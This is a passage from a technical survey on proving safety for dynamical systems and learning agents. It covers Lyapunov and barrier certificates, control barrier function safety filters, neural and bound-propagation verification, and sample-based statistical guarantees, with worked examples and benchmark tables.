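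| System | State variables | Certified result | Verification time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, mild | 2 | 95.6% of the true region (sum of squares: 94.2%) | 973 s | Liu and colleagues |
| Van der Pol, stiff | 2 | 85.1% (sum of squares: 70.9%) | 442 s | Liu and colleagues |
| Two power generators | 2 | 82.5% (sum of squares: 18.5%) | 3,375 s | Liu and colleagues |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Volume 2,947 (best earlier method: 488) | 4 s | Li and colleagues |
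| Pole on a cart | 4 | Volume 306 (best earlier method: 0.93) | 76,443 s | Li and colleagues |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | One level set that the system cannot leave | 209,504 s | Li and colleagues |
| Ten linked Van der Pol oscillators | 20 | A region for each oscillator, checked in parts | 46,611 s | Liu and colleagues |

The volumes are in each system's own units, so they can't be compared between rows. Part of the 330-fold gain for the pole on a cart may come from a better controller rather than a tighter certificate, because the earlier methods work with discrete time steps and train their own controllers.

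On the two-dimensional systems, α,β-CROWN took three or four seconds, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. On the pole on a cart, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer. The 20-dimensional result depends on the weak links between the oscillators, which allow the verifier to handle each one almost separately. On a 10-dimensional system that they didn't split up this way, Liu and colleagues had to keep the network so simple that it certified a smaller region than an ordinary quadratic V.

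Li and colleagues had no proof for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. They simulated more than a million trajectories from inside the estimated region, and every one converged, but a longer search could often still find states that violated Lyapunov's condition. In a controlled comparison on the pole and the six-variable quadrotor, systems trained without the counterexample stage also all passed the simulation test, but even an informal search found violations in every one. Such simulations don't amount to a Lyapunov certificate, though they can support a statistical claim with a stated chance of error.

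The six-variable result is weaker than the others. Li and colleagues checked V′ only in a very thin band around the edge of the level set, which proves that the system stays inside but not that it returns to rest. This is enough for an agent that only has to keep away from the press.

### Unsafe states and random disturbances

A region of attraction isn't necessarily safe, because a system can pass through a disastrous state on its way back to rest. Lowering c until the level set avoids every unsafe state solves this, but it may exclude most of the region if one unsafe state lies close to the rest point. In *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation*, Meng and Liu (2025) instead add the unsafe states to Zubov's equation as a condition on the boundary of the safe set. The solution's level sets then bend around the unsafe states, and a verified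 neural network gives a close inner estimate of the states that return to rest safely. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) derives a similar equation for systems that move in discrete steps, as a reinforcement learning agent does.

Random disturbances change the form of the guarantee. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, consider systems in which V falls only on average. If it never rises on average inside the level set V < c, a system that starts at x stays in the set forever with probability at least

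1 − V(x)/c

A robot that starts at a tenth of the permitted level has at least a 90% chance of never leaving the region, but the bound gives no guarantee for one that starts at the edge. The bound covers the entire future, so it is much stronger than one that gives the same probability for each step. It requires the noise to vanish at the rest point, which is a demanding assumption for a real factory floor.

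### Why the estimates come out too small

Most of these methods first find a region where V falls and then fit the largest level set inside it. A single state where V does not fall, if it lies at a low level of V, stops the level set from growing in any direction, even those where V does fall. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos attribute much of the lost region to this two-step approach. Their training objective counts the grid points that a level set could include, so the network learns to move violations to high levels of V, where they exclude less of the region.

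*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a typical example, a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a fixed height. V decreases on a larger set than any level set the method can certify, and the paper presents this as a sign that the real region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one. It may well be larger, but the point (1.05, 0.6) in the two-copy example shows that a decreasing V isn't enough to prove it.

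The proof methods also reduce the region that can be certified. Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so a sum-of-squares solver may reject a valid V. A neural network never solves Zubov's equation exactly, and a larger network would come closer but take longer to verify. In theory the verified level should approach 1, but Liu and colleagues could verify only 0.90 for the mild Van der Pol oscillator, 0.74 for the power generators and 0.64 for the stiff oscillator.

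An uncertain model shrinks the estimate further, often because some of the excluded starting states can actually diverge. In another version of the aircraft model, Packard and colleagues certified starting states up to 15.3 with exact dynamics, but only up to 7.7 when two physical parameters could vary. A start at 7.9 did diverge for some permitted values of those parameters. Allowing for unmodelled dynamics as well reduced the figure to 4.1. An agent that must learn its dynamics from scratch begins with far more uncertainty than this analysis allowed for.

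An estimate that is too small never causes the agent to break a press, but the agent loses reward and experience. An agent confined to the sum-of-squares region for the power generators could not visit four-fifths of the states from which the trusted controller would have recovered. If the best place to deliver a part corresponds to the state (0.9, 0.9) in the two-copy example, an agent with a quadratic certificate can never go there, although the state is safe. The certificate would need to be V = x⁸ + y⁸ for the certified region to include that state.

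The impact penalty is also impaired, because the agent's side-goal tables keep their starting values outside the certified set however long it trains. Turner and colleagues' convergence theorem can therefore apply, at best, to the smaller environment inside the set.

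## Barrier certificates: definition, synthesis and checking

A *barrier certificate* proves only that a system never gets from its starting states to the unsafe ones. A region of attraction shows that the robot will return to rest, which is more than the press requires. Because a barrier certificate doesn't require this, it also works for systems that never come to rest, such as a robot on an endless delivery round.

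### Three conditions

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, consider a system x′ = f(x, d), where d is a disturbance that can take any value in a known set. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B with three properties:

- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B′(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x, d) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) = 0, for every permitted d

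B starts at or below zero and would have to pass through zero to become positive. The third condition is meant to stop it there.

Take x′ = −x + x³ again, with starting states |x| ≤ 0.5 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 0.9, and try B = x² − 0.64. On the starting states B is at most 0.25 − 0.64 = −0.39, and on the unsafe states it is at least 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17. B is zero at x = ±0.8, where

B′ = −2x²(1 − x²) = −2 × 0.64 × 0.36 ≈ −0.46

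So all three conditions hold, and the system never leaves the set |x| ≤ 0.8.

Here B is the earlier Lyapunov function minus a constant, but a barrier certificate can also cover states that no Lyapunov function could. Suppose the same system starts between 1.2 and 2, and the unsafe states are those with x ≤ 0.9. Every trajectory from these starting states runs off to infinity, so there is no region of attraction to compute. Yet B = 1.1 − x is at most −0.1 on the starting states and at least 0.2 on the unsafe ones, and it falls at a rate of 0.23 at x = 1.1, where B is zero, so the system is safe even though it never settles. B has to fall only at its zero level, whereas V had to fall throughout the level set, but a barrier certificate does not guarantee that the robot can get back to its charging point.

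The third condition is too weak to guarantee safety. Let x′ = 1 and B = x³, with starting states x ≤ −1 and unsafe states x ≥ 1. B is zero only at x = 0, and B′ = 3x² is zero there too, so all three conditions hold. But the system moves from the starting state −1 to the unsafe state 1 in two units of time. More recent papers fix this by requiring B′ to be strictly negative wherever B is zero. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict condition of this kind and proves in Lean that it implies safety.

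A barrier certificate also covers a trajectory only while the trajectory stays in the domain where the certificate's conditions were checked. Cao and colleagues therefore treat safety and forward invariance as separate tasks. Safety requires that no trajectory reach an unsafe state before leaving the domain. Forward invariance also requires the whole set enclosed by the barrier to lie inside the domain. A certified safe set needs forward invariance because training may last far longer than the agent takes to cross the domain.

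An agent that moves in discrete steps can jump over the boundary without landing on it, so the third condition has to cover the whole set: from every state with B ≤ 0, the next state must also have B ≤ 0. Prajna and Jadbabaie handle the related problem of dynamics that change abruptly, such as when a robot picks up a heavy part. They give each mode its own barrier and require that no switch between modes leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0.

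### Filtering the agent's actions

The certificates described so far each apply to one fixed controller, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. A *control barrier function* avoids the need for a new proof after every update because it defines which actions are acceptable in each state without assuming a particular policy.

The usual setting is x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, such as a motor's force. By convention the sign flips, so that the safe set is where a function h is zero or more. In the definition given by Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, every state in the safe set must have at least one permitted action u for which

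∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. In general α can be any increasing function that is zero at zero, but a positive constant is the simplest choice. The safety margin h can then shrink at a rate of at most αh, so it stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

A *safety filter* applies this condition to each action that the agent proposes. It solves a *quadratic program*:

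minimise |u − u_agent|² over the permitted actions u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

If the agent's action meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes the closest action that meets it. Because x is known at each moment, the constraint is linear in u, and finding the closest action is a small convex problem.

Let x′ = u and h = 1 − x², so that the robot must keep |x| at or below 1, and let α = 1. At x = 0.9, h is 0.19 and its rate of change is −2xu = −1.8u. The condition h′ ≥ −αh becomes −1.8u ≥ −0.19, which allows any u up to about 0.106. If the agent proposes u = 1, the filter reduces it to 0.106. If it proposes 0.05 or −1, the filter leaves it unchanged. With α = 10 the limit would be about 1.06 and the filter would allow u = 1, so a larger α lets the agent approach the boundary faster and brake later.

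The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chose u_agent. Even if the action comes from a Q_AUP table that is still full of initial guesses, the filter keeps the robot inside the set. AUP's agents choose from a short list of moves instead of setting a force, so a filter for them would remove unacceptable moves from the list.

The safety guarantee depends on the filter running continuously, or nearly continuously. If the filter computed a speed limit of 0.106 at x = 0.9 and the robot then held that speed for a full second, it would reach 1.006, outside the set. The guarantee also depends on measuring x correctly. If a sensor read 0.8 when the robot was at 0.9, the filter would allow speeds up to 0.225, more than twice the correct limit.

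### When no action is good enough

Because motors and brakes have limits, the quadratic program may have no solution. In the earlier example, the robot rolling towards the press can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second. The obvious choice for h is the distance D to the press. D changes at a rate of −v, where v is the robot's speed, and this rate does not depend on its acceleration. When the robot is 1 metre from the press and moving at 2 metres per second, with α = 1, the condition is −2 ≥ −1, which is false whatever action the robot takes.

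Subtracting the stopping distance v²/2 from D solves the problem. The resulting function, h = D − v²/2, is zero at the edge of the safe set from the braking example. Under acceleration a, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a). Full braking, a = −1, keeps h constant, so every state in the set has an acceptable action. With α = 1, at 3 metres and 2 metres per second, h is 1 and the condition is −2(1 + a) ≥ −1, so the robot has to brake at half strength or harder. Coasting, the robot's no-op, is not allowed. With α = 4, the filter would permit any action in that state, including coasting.

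Engineers therefore have to check the condition, with the real input limits, at every state in the safe set before anyone relies on the filter. Passing this check guarantees a solution for each barrier separately, but two barriers may have no acceptable action in common, as when the robot must brake for the press while a forklift is close behind it. Engineers can keep the program solvable by allowing penalized violations of a condition, but this turns the hard limit back into a penalty.

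### Finding a barrier

Prajna and Jadbabaie searched for polynomial barriers with sum-of-squares programming. The problem is not convex, because the third condition applies only where B is zero, and that set depends on B itself. They first solve a stricter, convex version, in which B must not rise anywhere in the domain, with a single semidefinite program. They then use its solution to start an alternating search under the original condition. The stricter version rules out many good barriers, including x² − 0.64 in the example above if the domain extends past |x| = 1, because x² rises there.

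A neural network can represent more shapes. Vertovec and colleagues train their network on sampled states in two phases. It first learns to give positive values to safe states and negative values to unsafe ones. The training then gradually adds a penalty for violating the control barrier condition. As with neural Lyapunov functions, the trained network must still be proved valid.

Language models can also propose barriers, written as ordinary formulas. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a model to write candidates that a sum-of-squares solver then tests. Once B is fixed, the remaining problem is convex, and they report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional numerical methods.

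### Exact solvers and machine-checked proofs

The most direct test is to ask a solver for a counterexample, as in the loop for Lyapunov functions. For the third condition, the solver looks for a state where B = 0 and B′ ≥ 0. The search is inconclusive if the solver runs out of time, or if dReal returns a state that may only come close to violating the condition.

Cao and colleagues use Lean for the cases the solvers leave unsettled. In one example, a language model proposed the unit disc as the safe set for a system with two state variables, along with a controller whose inputs stay between −1 and 1. Solvers quickly proved that the inputs stay within their limits and that the disc contains every starting state and no unsafe ones. The condition on the boundary included a cosine, which two of the solvers can't handle. dReal can handle it only on a bounded domain, and this one was unbounded.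 The fourth solver ran out of time after 30 seconds. The language model then wrote a proof in Lean, which passed on the third attempt. The proof shows that the controller pushes the system inwards everywhere on the boundary, with h rising at a rate of at least 0.3.

The full method certified 81 of 105 systems, which included stability problems as well as barriers. It succeeded on 45 of the 54 safety tasks, taking just over six minutes on average, but on only 7 of the 13 forward invariance tasks, which took nearly twice as long. Thirteen is a small sample, but these are the tasks that matter for a certified safe set. When Cao and colleagues had the solvers check the 81 successful certificates without Lean, with 15 minutes for each condition, the solvers confirmed only 59. The other 22 all involved non-polynomial functions.

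They also rechecked certificates from older tools against the exact conditions. FOSSIL 2.0, which trains neural networks in a counterexample loop, had produced certificates for 8 of the 49 systems it could handle, and only 5 passed. For the other 3, dReal had given its inconclusive answer, which means a certificate may well be valid but has not been proved valid.

### Bounds over whole regions

The alternative to an exact solver is to divide the domain into regions and compute guaranteed bounds on each. The one-dimensional example can be done by hand. Suppose x lies between 0.5 and 1.05, and we want to show that B′ = −2x²(1 − x²) is negative wherever B = x² − 0.64 is zero.

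1. On the whole interval, x² is between 0.25 and 1.10, and 1 − x² is between −0.10 and 0.75. B′ could therefore be as high as 0.23, so the bound settles nothing and we split the interval in half.
2. Between 0.5 and 0.775, x² is at most 0.601. B is negative throughout and never zero, so we can discard this half.
3. Between 0.775 and 1.05, B′ could again be as high as 0.23, so we split once more.
4. Between 0.775 and 0.9125, B′ is at most −0.20, which proves the condition there.
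5. Between 0.9125 and 1.05, B is positive throughout, so we discard this piece and the proof is complete.

*Linear bound propagation*, which Vertovec and colleagues extend to control barrier functions, is a sharper version of this for neural networks. It encloses each curved activation function between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network layer by layer. The result is a pair of linear functions, one always below the network's output and one always above it. The condition also involves the network's slope, which is a product of terms from every layer. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, and so

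pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀

This replaces a product with a linear lower bound, and a similar inequality gives an upper bound. A Taylor expansion with a guaranteed error limit gives linear bounds on the dynamics. When everything is linear and each region is a triangle (or its equivalent in more dimensions), the worst case is always at a corner, so the program only needs to check the corners. If the result is inconclusive, the program splits the region along its longest edge. If bounds in the other direction show that the condition must fail, the program has found a counterexample.

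The verifier α,β-CROWN works on the same principle, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to apply it to barrier functions. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, had already used propagated bounds for networks built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear. The method of Vertovec and colleagues also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh, which gave the largest safe sets in their tests. They compared it with dReal on identical networks:

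| System | State variables | Hidden units per layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential and sine terms | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| Cubic, with two obstacles | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| Darboux (quadratic) | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| Point with two inputs | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | Not applicable |
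| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Not applicable |

Bound propagation proved the conditions over the whole domain in all six cases. It was hundreds of times faster than dReal where both finished, and it can handle much larger networks. It scales less well with the number of state variables. The cart-pole needed over three million regions, about a hundred times as many as the aircraft, with a network of the same size and only one more variable. The systems differ in other ways, so the extra variable doesn't account for all of that increase. None of the tests had more than four state variables.

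### Training until the loss is a proof

All the methods above train first and check afterwards. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, do both at once. An ordinary *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, measures errors at individual points. Theirs measures the worst possible error over entire sets:

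Loss = max(0, ε − L_unsafe) + max(0, U_start) + Σ max(0, ε + U_i)

Here L_unsafe is a guaranteed lower bound on B over the unsafe states, and U_start is a guaranteed upper bound on B over the starting states. The sum runs over small pieces that together cover every state where B is zero, and U_i is an upper bound on B′ over piece i. The small positive number ε makes the inequalities strict.

No term can be negative, so a loss of zero means every term is zero. B is then positive on the unsafe states, zero or less on the starting states, and falling wherever it is zero. These are the three conditions, so a network with zero loss is a valid certificate and needs no separate check. A positive loss is inconclusive, because the network may be wrong or the bounds may be loose.

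The bounds come from passing whole sets through the network as *zonotopes*, which are boxes that can be stretched and skewed. Training moves the zero level of B, so the program has to find it again after each update. It splits the domain and discards the parts where B can't be zero, much as in the hand calculation.

On 13 test systems with two to nine state variables, the method produced a valid certificate from all ten random starting networks. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared it with FOSSIL and with PRoTECT, a sum-of-squares tool. Some of the average times were:

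| Test system | State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential and sine terms | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | No result |
| Cubic polynomial | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 16.9 s |
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70% success) | 7.7 s |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80% success) | 67.8 s |
| Sine terms | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | No result |

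FOSSIL did far better here than in the tests by Cao and colleagues, where it certified 8 of 49 systems, so success rates depend heavily on which systems are tested.

The nine-variable certificate took about a second, but the barriers in these tests were too simple to show that the problem of dimension is solved. For every system with four or more variables, the network had a single linear layer, so B was a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant and its zero level was a flat plane. A flat plane can separate two sets, but it can't enclose a bounded region. In the nine-variable system, the first variable also grows at a rate close to 1 and the domain is only 0.6 wide in that direction, so every trajectory leaves the domain within about 0.6 units of time. The certificate correctly proves that no trajectory reaches an unsafe state before then, but an agent that trains for days needs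 a set that it never leaves.

Curved barriers were harder to train. On the four-variable linear system, networks with hidden layers succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings, and took 47 to 440 seconds on average, while the single-layer network succeeded every time in about a second. The two-variable system with exponential terms needed a curved barrier, and the single-layer network never succeeded on it.

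### What the checks take as known

These methods all need a description of the dynamics, but they differ in how exact it has to be. Sum-of-squares programming needs polynomial dynamics, or a polynomial system that encloses the true one. The solvers and Lean need a formula, whose parameters may be known only to within an interval. Set-based training needs a guaranteed enclosure of f over each piece of the zero level.

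Bound propagation is the most flexible method. If there is no formula for f or g, it can use a limit on how quickly they change as the state changes. It can also bound a neural network that models the dynamics in the same way as it bounds the barrier, so an agent's learned model could go straight into the verifier. But the proof would be about the model, and would apply to the factory only if someone had also bounded the model's error.

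The disturbance d in the original conditions can represent that error. Suppose the true system in the first example is x′ = −x + x³ + d, where d is whatever the model gets wrong. At the boundary, x = ±0.8, the error can add at most 1.6|d| to B′, which is −0.46 without it. The barrier therefore remains valid as long as |d| < 0.288 there. The barrier calculation doesn't establish that the error is this small, so the bound has to come from measurements of the real system.

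## Certificates learned from sampled data

Engineers can measure the real robot's behaviour at a state x by starting it there and recording its rate of change f(x), or its next state in discrete time. They can then check a Lyapunov or barrier condition at x without a formula for f, because they chose the function V or B themselves and know its slope everywhere. But they can measure only finitely many of the infinitely many states where the condition must hold. To cover the rest, they must either assume something about how the dynamics vary between samples or accept a weaker guarantee.

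### Extending each sample to its neighbours

The usual assumption is a *Lipschitz bound*, a number L such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for any two states x and y. A measurement at state s then limits what f can be nearby:

V′(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · f(s) + L |∇V(x)| |x − s|

V falls wherever the right-hand side is negative.

Suppose the system is x′ = −x + x³ again, but the engineers know only that L = 2 is a valid bound for |x| ≤ 1. With V = x², a sample at s proves that V falls at every state within |f(s)|/2 of s. At s = 0.55 they measure f = −0.384, so V falls at every state from 0.36 to 0.74. Eight samples, at ±0.1, ±0.27, ±0.55 and ±0.85, give a deterministic guarantee that V falls at every state with |x| between 0.06 and 0.96.

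The sample at 0.1 covers about a quarter as much as the one at 0.55, because f shrinks towards zero near the rest point. No finite number of samples reaches the rest point, so the engineers have to treat a small ball around it separately.

An even grid wastes samples because some regions need far denser sampling than others. An earlier method by Zhou and colleagues used 9 million evenly spaced samples for the Van der Pol oscillator. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, instead run a loop between a learner and a verifier, and take a new measurement only where the existing ones leave the condition undecided. A few thousand samples were enough for systems with two or three state variables, and in the best case the loop used less than 0.01% as many as the even grid. The loop always ends, either with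 a valid V or with a proof that the chosen family of functions contains essentially none.

Whether the certificate is valid depends on L. In the example, f has a slope of −1 at the rest point, so engineers who measured only near that point might choose L = 1. The sample at 0.85 would then seem to cover states up to 1.08, some of which lie outside the region of attraction. Any estimate of L from data carries this risk, because the steepest slope between two samples cannot exceed the true maximum and usually falls short of it. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) correct for the shortfall by fitting a statistical distribution to the steepest slopes, but L is then an estimate rather than a proven bound.

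### Testing a finished certificate on random states

Engineers who don't know L can still test a certificate statistically. Suppose they draw 3,000 fresh states independently at random and the condition holds at every one. If the condition failed at a random state with probability ε, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − ε)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for ε = 0.1%. So they can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, N samples with no failures give a 95% upper bound of 3/N on the failure probability.

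A bound on the fraction of states from which the system leaves a set in one step is much weaker than invariance. Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, call a set *ε-almost-invariant* if the system leaves it at the next step from at most a fraction ε of all permitted states. Trajectories that start elsewhere in the set may still reach those few states and then leave. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the system adds 0.0005 to it at every step. The system leaves at the next step only from the last 0.05% of the set, and 3,000 random samples have a 22% chance of missing that strip. Engineers who saw no failures in the samples would then correctly report a failure probability of at most 0.1% per step, even though every trajectory leaves the set within 2,000 steps.

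A learning agent also doesn't visit states at random. If the quickest delivery route runs close to the press, the robot will keep returning to the riskiest states.

### The scenario approach

The 3,000-sample test requires states that played no part in producing the certificate. If a program adjusts the coefficients of B until every sample passes, a clean result is no surprise. The *scenario approach* calculates what such a result is still worth. It applies to convex problems, which include fitting a polynomial barrier, since the sampled conditions are linear in the coefficients. If the program chooses d numbers using N random samples, the chance that its certificate has a failure probability above ε is at most

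Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i samples out of N. For d = 1 this is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same as for the fresh-sample test. A quadratic barrier in three variables has ten coefficients, and the program used by Salamati and colleagues chooses three further numbers, so d = 13. A limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence then takes about 19,400 samples instead of 3,000.

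Engineers can avoid this drawback by fitting the barrier on some samples and testing it on 3,000 new ones. If the barrier fails and they refit it, they need new test samples, because the old ones have become training data.

Both calculations concern a random state. To cover every state, Salamati and colleagues combine the scenario bound with a Lipschitz bound. Their program maximizes the margin by which a barrier satisfies the conditions. The states that fall short of this margin have a total probability of at most ε, so they can't fill a ball whose probability exceeds ε. Each of them therefore lies within some small distance r of a state that has the margin. Over that distance, the conditions can change by at most L·r, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If the margin exceeds L·r, the conditions hold everywhere.

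They tested this on the temperatures of three connected rooms, treating the model as unknown. They drew 6 million random states and simulated the next step 400 times from each to average out the noise. The barrier passed because its margin, 0.46, exceeded L·r, which was 0.39. This guarantees, with 99% confidence, that rooms starting at 17 to 18°C have at least an 80% chance of staying below 29°C for the next 15 minutes. The true chance is close to 100%, because the model has no heater and the outside air is at 10°C, so the rooms cool. Even with the exact model, a barrier of this kind guaranteed only 87.5%, so sampling accounts for less than half of the gap between the 80% guarantee and the true chance.

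### Learning from whole trajectories

In the drifting example, a few long trajectories would have exposed the problem. Wang and Jungers use this idea to strengthen their guarantee. They start N trajectories at random permitted states and record the longest time t that any of them takes to leave the permitted set. With 3,000 trajectories, they can be 95% confident that states whose trajectories stay for t steps but leave later make up at most 0.1% of all permitted states. Nobody can run a trajectory forever, so they assume that one will never leave if it has stayed for a long time and keeps close to its earlier path.

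Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, learn the certificate itself from trajectories. They record n trajectories from random starting states and look for a V that satisfies its condition at every moment along all of them, with a margin γ to spare. The error they bound is the probability that V fails somewhere along a new trajectory from a random start. For a smooth family of functions with k parameters, which can be a neural network, the bound is of the order

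k (log n)³ / (γ² n)

Under the bound, doubling the number of parameters requires roughly twice as many trajectories. The bound leaves out constants that may be large, so in the experiments the error was mostly measured on separate test trajectories.

In one of these experiments, a simulated four-legged robot received a random push and a hand-tuned controller brought it back to a standing position. With 50,000 trajectories for training and another 10,000 for testing, the typical upper limit on the error rate was 1.11%, with 99% confidence. Holding back a tenth of the training data for testing instead raised the limit to 1.99%. An error here means that V did not fall as required at some step, though the robot may still have stayed on its feet.

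Boffi and colleagues also use their error bound to prove a result about all states except those near the edge of the sampled region or the rest point. If the starting states from which V fails to fall at the required rate fill only a small volume, each one has a good starting state nearby. They assume that trajectories that start close together stay close, so V must fall at nearly the required rate along the bad trajectory too, until it comes near the rest point. Halving the size of the uncovered ball around the rest point takes about 16 times as many trajectories in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in six. The assumption that trajectories stay close is also stronger than the stability that V is meant to prove.

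In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) obtain a usable bound on the failure probability for neural networks without needing a Lipschitz bound. Their training algorithm keeps a list of the trajectories that influenced the result, called a *compression set*. Training on that list alone would produce the same network, so the other trajectories act somewhat like fresh tests. The bound on the failure probability gets smaller as the list gets shorter.

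They tested it with 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps each and a confidence of 99.999%. For a safe system with two state variables, the barrier had a failure probability of at most 4.4% on a new trajectory. Directly checking whether each sampled trajectory had stayed safe gave a better limit, 1.1%, and took six seconds instead of about two hours. For a system with eight variables, the limits were 1.9% with the barrier and 1.1% with the direct check. They then enlarged the unsafe region so that some trajectories entered it. About 1.3% of new trajectories were unsafe, and the limit was 3.8% with the direct check and 38.7% with the barrier. The direct check is the better way to learn how often a fixed controller fails, but it doesn't produce a barrier that engineers could later use to design a controller.

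A guarantee for random trajectories needs far fewer samples than one for every state. On a model of an electric motor, an earlier method that covers every state needed 257,149 samples for 99% confidence. Rickard and colleagues needed 1,000 trajectories to limit the risk to 1% at the same confidence. On a system with four variables, 10¹⁹ samples would have given the earlier method a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, while 1,000 trajectories still limited the risk to 2%.

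These limits apply only to the controller that produced the trajectories. To cover a changing policy, the samples have to range over actions as well as states, as they do when Salamati and colleagues extend their method to controller design. Each action variable adds a dimension to the space the samples must fill.

### SCORE and the search for the worst state

Random samples rarely hit a small bad region, so Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, search for the worst state directly. For a given V and level set, they want to know whether the highest value of V′ is negative. They proceed in four steps:

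1. Start many searches at random states and let each climb towards higher values of V′, with some random noise so that it can escape small peaks.
2. Divide the searches into blocks and keep the highest final value from each block.
3. Fit these block maxima with a distribution from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The fitted distribution has an upper end, which estimates the true maximum of V′.
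4. Resample the maxima to get an upper confidence limit for that end. Accept the level set if the limit is negative and the distribution fits the data.

The result covers every state in the set except a small inner region, which another method must certify first. But it holds only if the highest peak of V′ is isolated, with no flat top, and the searches have run long enough to settle into their long-run distribution. Both conditions are hard to check. If V′ is positive on one narrow spike that every search misses, the block maxima may still fit the distribution, and SCORE will accept an unsafe set. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that finite runs can't establish adequate coverage in general, and they call the result a conditional statistical certificate.

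On the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the true region. SCORE certified 83% with the same polynomial, at 99% confidence, and 37% with a simpler V of its own. It also accepted a system with 500 state variables within a ten-minute limit, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, whereas sum-of-squares programming stopped at 20 variables. But that system was linear, so solving AᵀP + PA = −I would have proved its stability exactly. The test shows that the search is fast, but not that it finds the worst state of a complicated nonlinear system. *SCORE* reports the time limit for this test but no sample count.

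SCORE still needs a model, even though it is statistical. Climbing towards higher V′ requires the gradient of V′, and computing that gradient requires a formula for f or a simulator that can supply derivatives.

### k-inductive barriers from a single trajectory

At the other extreme, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, need only five to seven measured states. They assume that the next state has the form

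x⁺ = A·D(x)

where D(x) is a known list of terms, such as x₁, x₂ and sin x₁, and A is an unknown matrix. The list may contain terms that the system doesn't use, but it must contain every term that it does. If the measurements have no noise and the trajectory is varied enough, linear algebra recovers the dynamics exactly. They then train a neural barrier on the recovered model and check it with a solver, in the usual counterexample loop.

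They also relax the barrier conditions. An ordinary barrier in discrete time must not rise at any step. A *k-inductive* barrier may rise by up to ε at a single step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than it was at the start:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state
- B rises by at most ε in one step, wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε
- B after k steps is at most B(x), wherever B(x) ≤ 0

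A system that starts with B ≤ 0 returns to B ≤ 0 every k steps. In between, B can rise at most k − 1 times, so it never exceeds (k − 1)ε and the system never reaches an unsafe state. The set where B ≤ 0 is not forward invariant, because the system may leave it for a few steps. Adding the states that the system passes through during those steps gives a forward invariant set.

| Test system (two state variables) | Terms in the list | Measured states | k | Training points |
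|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 5 | 6 | 3 | 100 |
| Pendulum | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Exponential and sine terms | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1,000 |

The training points come from the recovered model, so they require no further measurements. Wooding and colleagues obtained a verified barrier for each of the three systems. The polynomial system took seven rounds of training and checking, and the system with exponential terms took two. The solver found a counterexample each time it checked one of these barriers against the ordinary conditions. A different function might have satisfied those conditions, so these tests don't prove that the relaxation was necessary.

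The proof relies on the list of terms instead of the millions of samples used for the three rooms, so an error in the list could invalidate it.

### What each guarantee covers

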